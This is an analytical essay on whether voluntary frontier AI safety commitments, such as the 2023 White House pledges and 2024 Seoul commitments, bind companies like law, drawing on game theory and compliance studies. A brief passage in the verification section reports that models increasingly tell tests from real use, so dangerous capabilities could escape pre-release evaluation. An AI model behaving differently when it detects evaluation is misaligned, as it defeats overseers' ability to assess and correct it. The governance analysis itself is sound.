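# Nonbinding Frontier AI Commitments: Do Coordinated Pledges Hold Like Law or Lapse Like Company Policy?

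## What a nonbinding commitment is, and what the comparison can show

A nonbinding commitment, or pledge, is a public promise, usually to a government, whose text sets no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments have asked the companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time) to make such promises together at the White House in 2023, around the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and again in the United States in 2026. The companies that agree, called signatories, make promises such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and telling the public what the tests found.

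The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. It counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers usually report test results in a model card (or system card), a document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

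A framework that a company writes for itself is a unilateral default, meaning a restriction that one company adopts alone and can change or drop alone. A law carries a penalty, such as a fine, that an authority imposes for breaking it. Coordinated pledges fall somewhere between the two, and their record bears on a wider dispute about whether any restriction on AI can last.

### The abandoned box

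Many early writers on advanced AI assumed that anyone who built a dangerous system would keep it isolated. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied one version of the idea, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and found that even this raised considerable difficulties. On the website of their book on AI and human extinction, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall more relaxed sceptics, who used to tell them that nobody would be dumb enough to give such a machine much freedom and that it would surely sit in a physical and digital box, dealing only with trained gatekeepers (*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, If Anyone Builds It).

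The physicist Max Tegmark once listed four things that older advice would have ruled out: teaching a powerful AI to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (an interface through which outside programmers can send it requests) and starting an arms race. *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*, which reproduces the list, concludes that developers have already done all four. OpenAI gave a version of its GPT-3 model a text-based web browser as early as 2021, and *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, describes current models as browsing the internet and answering emails. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more by the start of 2026.

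Yudkowsky and Soares give a commercial explanation. An AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and companies make money from AIs that can do things like read a customer's email. They argue that if one company had kept its system tightly isolated, a more reckless builder would have gained control of the future.

Isolation looked like the obvious precaution, but it would have cost the system's owner revenue, and it disappeared with little resistance. Someone could conclude from this that any restriction that costs as much will also disappear, even one backed by a statute.

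Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The future of AI is already written*, without mentioning isolation. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and argue from the history of technology that bans only delay inventions that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. The three say nuclear power is not a counterexample, because coal and gas can replace it, and that nuclear weapons are a fairer test, because nothing else does the same job. They accept human cloning as a genuine counterexample, but a weak one, because its benefits would take decades or longer to arrive and it has been feasible for only a generation.

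Other writers focus on enforcement. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) argues that a global ban on AI would likely be unenforceable from the start, partly because chips and data centres are easier to spread out and hide than uranium enrichment plants. Matthew Barnett goes further, saying that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes his remark in order to dispute it.

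Outsiders expected laboratories to isolate their AI systems, but no group of laboratories seems to have signed a promise to do so. The people most worried about AI had little reason to campaign for isolation, since many of them thought it would fail anyway. Its disappearance is good evidence about what happens to a burdensome precaution that nobody has promised and nobody enforces, but weak evidence about the effect of fines.

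The historical argument also concerns a bigger step than the pledges ask for. Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, but they think forgoing it is impossible. The Quillette essay calls regulation essential if the risks are what many experts say. A pledge to test a model before release does not permanently give up any technology. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, rejects even the broader claim, replying to the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism* that societies can advance some technologies ahead of others. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the isolation story as bluntly as anyone, but conclude from it that there should be a binding international ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that a state that understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead.

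Coordinated pledges are useful here because they have some features of law but not others. Like a default, a pledge has no fine behind it. But it adds publicity and coordination, meaning that several companies accept the same restriction together, so each can expect its rivals to bear the same burden. Some pledges add verification, in which someone outside the company checks that it did what it promised. Some come with government pressure, the prospect that a state will legislate, investigate or retaliate if companies ignore the pledge.

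If companies have kept costly pledges under these conditions, then restrictions on AI can hold even without a law, and the pessimist is wrong. Lapsed pledges would prove less, because pledges would lapse both if no restriction on AI can hold and if restrictions hold only when companies are penalized for breaking them.

### Two firms and one restriction

Suppose two firms, A and B, share one costly restriction, such as delaying each release until outside testers have finished. Each firm either keeps the restriction or drops it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below include everything a firm cares about, both profit and safety. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

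| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to keep the restriction, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by dropping it, because A then ships early while B waits. If A expects B to drop it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A does better by dropping it in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of situations in which parties who each follow their own interest all end up worse off.

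If both firms sign a pledge to keep the restriction, their incentives do not change. Even if A is certain that B will honour its word, A still prefers the 5 it gets by dropping the restriction to the 3 it gets by keeping it.

A large enough penalty makes keeping the restriction the better choice for each firm. The expected penalty for dropping it, F, is the fine multiplied by the chance that an authority detects the breach and collects. If the other firm keeps the restriction, dropping it earns 5 − F, which is less than the 3 from keeping it once F exceeds 2. If the other firm drops it, dropping it too earns 1 − F, which is less than the 0 from keeping it once F exceeds 1. So with F above 2, each firm keeps the restriction whatever it expects the other to do. If the authority catches and fines one breach in four, the fine must exceed 8.

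If the penalty is between 1 and 2, a firm wants to keep the commitment when its rival drops it and to drop it when its rival keeps it. In the stable outcome, one firm complies and the other profits from its compliance. A law with too small a penalty can therefore split an industry, which from the outside would look much like a pledge that only some firms kept. If a firm loses customers, staff or trust by breaking its promise, that loss works like a fine, and in this example it too must be worth more than 2 for both firms to comply.

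The picture changes when firms share more of the danger, or gain less from going alone:

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps, A now earns 4 by keeping and 3 by dropping. If B drops, A still does better by dropping, earning 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they fear the others will desert. It has two stable outcomes, one where both firms keep and one where both drop, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will keep with probability q, keeping is worth 4q to A and dropping is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. A therefore does better by keeping when q is above one half. A pledge that raises each firm's confidence in the other above that point is enough, without any fine.

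The pledge has to be believed, and a signature alone may not be enough. In the table, a firm that secretly intends to drop earns 3 if its rival keeps and 1 if its rival drops, so it wants to reassure the rival and has every reason to sign. Because honest and dishonest firms both sign, the pledge's credibility has to come from something else, such as past conduct, an outside check, or a visible sacrifice the firm has already made.

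Government pressure can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which trust matters and a pledge can work. Suppose that, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state will pass a law that lowers every firm's payoff by 3 as soon as any firm drops the restriction. A firm that drops it alone now gets 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both firms kept it. If its rival drops the restriction, the law passes either way, and the firm is still better off by 1 dropping it too. A pledge made under threat of legislation may therefore fail once firms stop expecting the legislation, even though the pledge itself hasn't changed.

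Which game AI companies are in depends partly on how much of the risk they think will fall on themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race over many rounds in which the unsafe choice earns more in each round whatever the opponent does. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round, against 1 each for two safe players, so a single round poses no dilemma. But unsafe play builds up a private risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two always-safe players expect 59 points each, while two always-unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair therefore does better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. Firms that put their own risk below such a threshold will see a pledge as only a disadvantage, while firms that put it far above will see their situation as Yudkowsky and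 Soares expect states to see theirs. The experiment's designers chose these numbers, which are not estimates of the true odds, but the example shows how a disagreement about risk can lead firms to disagree about whether a pledge is in their interest.

### Repeating the game

Companies release many models and can react to one another, so suppose the two firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each keeps the restriction until the other drops it, then drops it for good. Let d be the value a firm puts today on one unit of payoff in the next round. A firm with a d of 0.9 is patient, while one with a d of 0.2 cares mostly about the current release.

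Dropping the commitment raises a firm's payoff from 3 to 5 in the current round, but lowers it from 3 to 1 in every later round. If the firm values each round at d times the one before, the future losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, which sums to 2d/(1 − d). Keeping the commitment is at least as good as dropping it when that sum is at least 2, which happens when d is one half or more. So if a firm values the next round at least half as much as the present one, the fear of losing the arrangement can deter it from dropping the commitment, as a fine would.

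This all depends on the other firm seeing the breach. If that firm has only a probability p of discovering it in each round, and cannot infer it from its own results, the minimum d from the same calculation is 1/(1 + p).

| Chance per round that the rival learns of a breach | Least value of the next round at which keeping pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
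| 0% | never |

Verification raises p, so it can replace part of a penalty. Detection speed also matters. If every breach is discovered, but one round late, the dropper collects its gain twice and the minimum rises to about 0.71. A safety report published long after the model it describes has the same weakness.

AI poses a further difficulty because an outside check can confirm that a company ran its tests without confirming that the tests found the model's dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A company might keep its promise to test, pass outside checks, and still release a model that exceeds its own capability threshold.

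The repeated game also has weaknesses. The only punishment available is for every firm to drop the safety measure permanently, which hurts the public as well as the offender. With more than two firms, a single defector outside the group can cause cooperation to collapse. Firms that expect the race to end soon, with a winner who keeps the lead, have a low d almost by definition. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual dropping remains a stable outcome whatever the value of d.

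### Signing together and promising conditionally

Coordination was supposed to assure each firm that its rivals would carry the same burden. Signing a common text gives only part of that assurance, because each company makes its own promise, typically to a government, and does not make it conditional on the others keeping theirs.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains the theory behind the difference. In a model that Ludovic Renou published in 2009, each player can commit beforehand to a limited set of actions. This helps everyone in some games, but in the prisoner's dilemma no such one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation. With the payoffs above, if A commits to keep, B's best reply is to drop and earn 5, which leaves A with 0. Kalai and colleagues (2010) let players make promises that depend on the promises of others. If both firms say "I keep, provided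 you have made this same promise", both keep and earn 3. If either withdraws its promise, the other is released and both earn only 1, so neither gains by withdrawing and cooperation is stable.

These results assume that players keep their commitments, which a nonbinding pledge does not guarantee. Ordinary pledges also fall short because they are unconditional. Better drafting could make them conditional, but it would not ensure that they are kept.

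Real company policies sometimes refer to rivals, though not always helpfully. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines OpenAI's safety framework and finds that it calls for assessing "competitive dynamics" so that the company can be more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities when others have them. On that reading, the clause supports the hypothesis of a race to the bottom. One could defend the clause as the threat in a conditional promise, since a rival that wants OpenAI to stay careful would have a reason to stay careful too. But that defence requires a restriction that both sides have accepted and an agreed way to tell when one of them has dropped it. Without those, a firm can use a rival's lapse to excuse its own.

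### Five points of comparison

We can tell whether a set of pledges has held like law or lapsed like company policy only if we know what each outcome would look like in the record.

| | A record like law | A record like unilateral defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | Nearly every firm in scope complies, and on time | Willing firms join; the rest arrive late or stay out |
| Costly terms | Firms carry out the expensive terms along with the cheap ones | Firms skip the terms that cost time, money or secrecy |
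| Survival under revision | Terms outlast new leadership and new competition, and only a public procedure can change them | A firm rewrites a term when it begins to hurt |
| Response to breach | Someone outside notices, demands an explanation and imposes a cost | The firm meets criticism, or silence |
| Effect on reluctant firms | Firms that dislike the rule change their conduct | Only firms that already agreed with the rule follow it |

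The law column describes law that works as intended, but many statutes go unenforced, and some firms treat fines as an operating cost. The fair comparison is therefore with the actual laws that now cover the same promises.

Take-up is the weakest evidence of the five, because signing requires little and, as the stag hunt shows, is attractive even to a firm that intends to defect. Compliance with burdensome terms is much stronger evidence. A company that publishes a document it was going to publish anyway behaves the same under both payoff tables, so only a term that delays a release or exposes a secret distinguishes a firm that feels bound from one that does not. Survival under revision takes time to observe, and the oldest of these pledges dates from 2023. If nobody has yet had a reason to remove a term, its survival is not evidence that it binds.

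*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can require the actor to justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Verification supplies the information and a penalty supplies the judgment. Rost finds all three in the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI, where manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can order a recall. An AI pledge might satisfy one condition and fail the others, so asking only whether there was accountability after a breach would miss which conditions the pledge met.

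Rost compares six arrangements and includes the laboratories' voluntary commitments because, he argues, they are the mechanism in use for the most capable systems. He admits that his sample cannot show whether governance of those systems is weak because they are too capable for their overseers to assess or because the laboratories designed it that way. The same problem affects any comparison of pledges with law. Drug and device regulators deal mostly with products that their reviewers can evaluate, and a fine does not help a reviewer who cannot tell whether a test result is real.

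A pledge's effect on reluctant firms is the hardest thing to establish and probably the most important. If the companies that sign would have behaved that way anyway, even perfect compliance doesn't show that the pledge had any effect. Testing for an effect requires knowing what a firm did before it signed, or what comparable firms did without signing. Ideally, one would also find a company that complained about a term and carried it out anyway.

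## The 2023 White House commitments: how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House about how they would develop AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the same promises that September, in slightly different wording. Apple joined the other 15 on 26 July 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety*.

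In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 commitments as the first major ones that top AI companies made to governments, and score all 16 signatories on how far each kept them. Their study is the most thorough record of compliance so far, though its scores need careful interpretation.

### The eight promises

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the promises under safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, meaning that testers inside and outside the company would attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, a model's use of tools and physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such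 as discrimination. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments.

On security, the companies agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it and to set up a programme to detect insider threats. They also agreed to use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

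The companies made four promises under the heading of trust. They would mark AI-made audio and images so that users can recognize them, publish a report with each significant new model, research societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer. The reports should include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

In July 2023, the promises on red-teaming, weights, bounties, marking and reports covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the commitments therefore did not cover any system no more capable than GPT-4. If the comparison is with the models available at the time of each new release, a firm that always trailed the leader could publish model after model without having promised to test any of them.

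The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares each new model with the signing company's own best model instead. This brings new models from firms behind the leaders into scope, but a company can still release a model weaker than its flagship without the commitments applying. The September text also adds qualifiers. Companies would red-team in ways consistent with their contractual obligations, and would attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

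In both versions the companies "intend" the commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House likewise called them an "important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration was drafting an executive order at the time and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

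The companies therefore signed under government pressure, but the pressure was weak because the administration planned to regulate whether or not they kept their commitments.

### After the change of administration

President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Trump administration later rescinded it. The companies' commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note, because nobody rescinded them. By their own terms, they still apply unless other regulation has replaced them, but the text does not specify whose regulation would count. Anthropic now publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, a California law. A company could argue that such a state law ends part of its 2023 commitments, or that only a federal law could.

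Even under Biden, no official was responsible for checking compliance. An early Macau Daily Times report, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues call the lack of a monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. After the Biden administration left office, any complaint about a lapse had to come from outside government.

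In early 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its online transparency hub, apparently without announcing it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. A separate Biden-era pledge on AI-generated sexual abuse images stayed up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported.

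In July 2026 Anthropic updated its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments. Under each practice it lists related pledges, including a G7 code of conduct and the 2024 Seoul commitments, but never the 2023 White House commitments. It still describes the promised practices of red-teaming by outsiders, bug bounties, model reports and information sharing. Anthropic may be keeping a promise it no longer advertises, or it may do these things for reasons that never depended on the promise.

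### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. One is whether the company reports its model's capabilities, and another is whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and no point where the documents fell short or the researchers could find none.

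The researchers scored companies only on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. They first collected model cards, policies, research papers and press releases by hand, then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, to catch documents they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

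Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this rate is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though the researchers call it substantial. On average, about seven of each company's 30 points depended on the discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

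OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent). Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. IBM followed at 53.3, then Nvidia and Salesforce at 50.0 and Cohere at about 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3.

The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September ones, by 69.0 percent to 44.6 percent, but the July group consists of the six members plus Inflection, which scored more like the September signatories. Membership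 therefore fits the scores better than the signing date.

Part of the members' lead comes from the scoring method. Forum membership counted as evidence that a company shares information with its rivals and that it belongs to a body that circulates information on risks. These two indicators account for about 5 of the 34 percentage points separating the groups.

The averages for each promise, with the indicators that most and fewest companies met, look like this:

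| Promise | Average | Met most often | Met least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Outside testers (8 of 16) | Tests for every listed risk (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Belonging to a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Protecting weights | 17% | Security practices for weights (4) | Insider-threat programme (1) |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | AI systems in an existing bug bounty (7) | New bounties, contests or prizes (4) |
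| Marking AI-made media | 92% | Images, detection tools, shared standards (15 each) | Audio (14) |
| Public reports | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations; adversarial test results (5 each) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowered trust and safety team (2) |
| AI for society's challenges | 35% | Research and development (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

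The paper gives inconsistent figures for the average score. The conference version gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its main text, and the longer version's abstract gives 53 percent. The 16 company scores printed in the text average 52.5 percent.

The figures for weight security conflict more plainly. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. They also report that 11 companies scored zero and that none got full marks. With three indicators, the other five companies could earn at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 available, so the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent. The scores given in the text for those five total 8 points, or 16.7 percent.

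Palantir's score accounts for most of the difference between the text and the charts. The text lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, but the charts give it all three points. That raises the average for weight security to 22.9 percent and Palantir's total from 36.7 to 46.7 percent. The charts also give Scale AI 40 percent, while the text gives 36.7. With both changes, the overall average becomes 53.3 percent. The mean of 40.7 percent for companies outside the Frontier Model Forum also uses the chart scores; the text scores give 39.3. The same six companies rank highest either way, but the better figures to use are 17 percent for weight security and "a little over half" for the overall average.

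### What the points measure

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Adobe red-teams its image generator Firefly internally, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because its documents don't make clear which risks the testers covered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reports, and that a company might reasonably keep quiet about how it protects its model weights.

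In the red-teaming promise, the companies also undertook to disclose their testing and safety procedures in their published reports. The 16 companies earned 89 of 160 points, or 56 percent, on the red-teaming and reporting promises together. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, though the text lets companies withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible, and some models may have fallen outside the scope. Eight companies scored zero for outside reporting of vulnerabilities. The paper points out that secrecy is hard to accept as an excuse for those scores too, since a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.

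Companies earned some other points too easily. Eight of the 16 make no image or audio models, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them the full four points for marking AI-made media. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls to about 50 percent. The researchers made no such allowance on securing model weights for firms that largely do not develop models, although they concede that the promise makes little sense for those firms. Every company also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The researchers could not tell whether members share information on risks there.

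The scorers were also lenient about contradictory conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The scorers had to make choices like this because the promises were vague, and they came to question whether such high-level commitments mean anything.

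With these allowances made, companies did better on terms that required little effort than on more demanding ones. All 16 described what their models can do, as any firm selling a product would, and 15 listed forbidden uses. Only five published safety evaluations, and only two showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list. This is what we would expect if companies treated the commitments much like their own policies.

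The pattern has exceptions. Companies averaged 35 percent on supporting AI for society's greatest challenges, a pledge that sounds easy to keep. The score was low partly because the researchers did not count ordinary commercial services, so Amazon got no credit for selling AI services to businesses that develop drugs. The eight companies whose models generate images or audio averaged 84 percent on marking that content, even though doing so takes substantial engineering. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains an industry standard for showing where a file came from. Companies may keep a difficult promise more readily when a shared standard makes clear what to build, or the firms most willing to mark their content may be the ones that joined the coalition.

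### What journalists found

Reporters, who could use evidence that the scoring excluded, reached similar conclusions on the first anniversary of the pledges. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed laboratories for a project called AI Lab Watch, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a capability the White House text explicitly names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

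Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ran five months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for rewarding outside reports. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the meantime, but Wang and colleagues were also applying what they considered a minimum standard. Stein-Perlman also thought that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied.

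OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming have a similar weakness. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The scoring method leaves out press reports and whistleblowers, so a hurried test counts the same as a careful one if the company's documents describe it well.

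*MIT Technology Review* questioned the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection answered. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less progress on information sharing, outside reporting and public reports. The companies were more satisfied with their progress. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) reported in November that the companies said they were working to fulfil the pledges, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

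Nobody seems to have rescored the companies on evidence from after 2024, although Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources for reuse. The scores therefore cover only conduct under the Biden administration, which received the promises. They leave out later conduct, such as Google's failure to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro on time.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

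Four days after the first signing, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that red-teaming was already common practice among AI companies. A year later, a review in *MIT Technology Review* credited companies with more red-teaming and more watermarks. But according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it was not clear what the commitments had changed.

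Wang and colleagues did not score companies' conduct before July 2023, and they scored no company that had refused to sign. xAI and Mistral, which joined the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, might have served as a comparison. The researchers suspect that the July signatories scored higher than later ones because the commitments already suited their business better. If so, the scores reflect which companies signed first more than the effect of signing. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment six months after any future pledge, partly to show whether they changed their practices.

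The Frontier Model Forum is the result most plausibly caused by the pledge. The companies promised to "establish or join" a forum for safety standards, and four of them founded one the same month. But they were presumably planning it while they discussed the text with the White House, so they may have promised only what they already intended to do.

The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute are stronger evidence of outside influence. They gave government testers direct access to the companies' models, which a company is unlikely to arrange without a government body to work with. But the other 14 signatories had also promised to work toward sharing information with governments, and Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that any of them did anything comparable. The institute may therefore have had more effect than the pledge.

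Apple comes closest to a before-and-after test, since it signed a year late and the evidence cutoff came five months after it signed. It scored four points, for joining the consortium, describing its models' capabilities, doing safety research and advancing privacy. It was also the only maker of image and audio models to score zero on marking their output. Five months is a short time, and Apple may do more than it publishes, but its public record so far gives little evidence that signing changed its conduct.

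## The 2024 Seoul commitments: who published a safety framework, and when

Most of the White House promises described good conduct, which is hard for outsiders to assess. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by a set date, so anyone could check whether they had done so.

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and announced 16 signatories, which the UK government listed in its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine had already made the White House promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, xAI from the United States, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China.

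### What the signatories promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. Finally, it agreed to describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one.

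Companies could continue to develop and deploy such a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not reduce the risk enough.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. Its tests show that a new model can do this. It adds filters that block such requests, tests again, and concludes that the remaining risk is below its threshold. The company can release the model without breaking its Seoul commitment, which requires it to stop only if it concludes that no filter, access limit or other safeguard would be enough. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and its home government has a say in the threshold only "as appropriate".

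Other terms have similar qualifiers. Companies would tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help check their frameworks. A company's approach "may evolve in the future", so a signatory can rewrite its framework alone, as it could a policy it had adopted independently, but it has pledged to announce any change publicly and give its reasons.

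The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A developer whose best model is less capable than the leading models could argue that it has no frontier model for a framework to cover. CNAS found a similar gap in the July 2023 White House text.

The signatories also affirmed all eight White House promises, from red-teaming to building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. Mistral, Samsung and the other newcomers had never made these promises to the White House, and nobody seems to have scored them on whether they kept them.

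The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The commitments set no penalty for missing that date and assigned no official to check whether companies met it. No company made its promise conditional on its rivals keeping theirs.

Supporters expected the commitments to work largely through publicity. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the press release that he expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

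### Counting the frameworks

The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows its last update on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, when new signatories were added. Two nonprofits checked which companies had published safety frameworks.

In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 signatories, because four companies had joined the original 16. Comparing the lists shows that the four were Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax.

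| Signatory | First safety framework | Against the February 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2024 | Before Seoul |
| Naver | 2024 | By the deadline |
| Magic (joined later) | Probably 2024 | By the deadline |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Early 2025 | By the deadline, or within days of it |
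| xAI | Draft in early 2025; full version dated 20 August 2025 | Draft on time, full version late |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By March 2025 | Apparently a few weeks late |
| IBM | None; a summary of existing AI governance practices | Not published |
| Samsung | None for frontier models; a framework for AI on its devices | Not published |
| Mistral, Zhipu | None by June 2026 | Not published |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | Not published |
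| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined later) | None by December 2025 | Not published |

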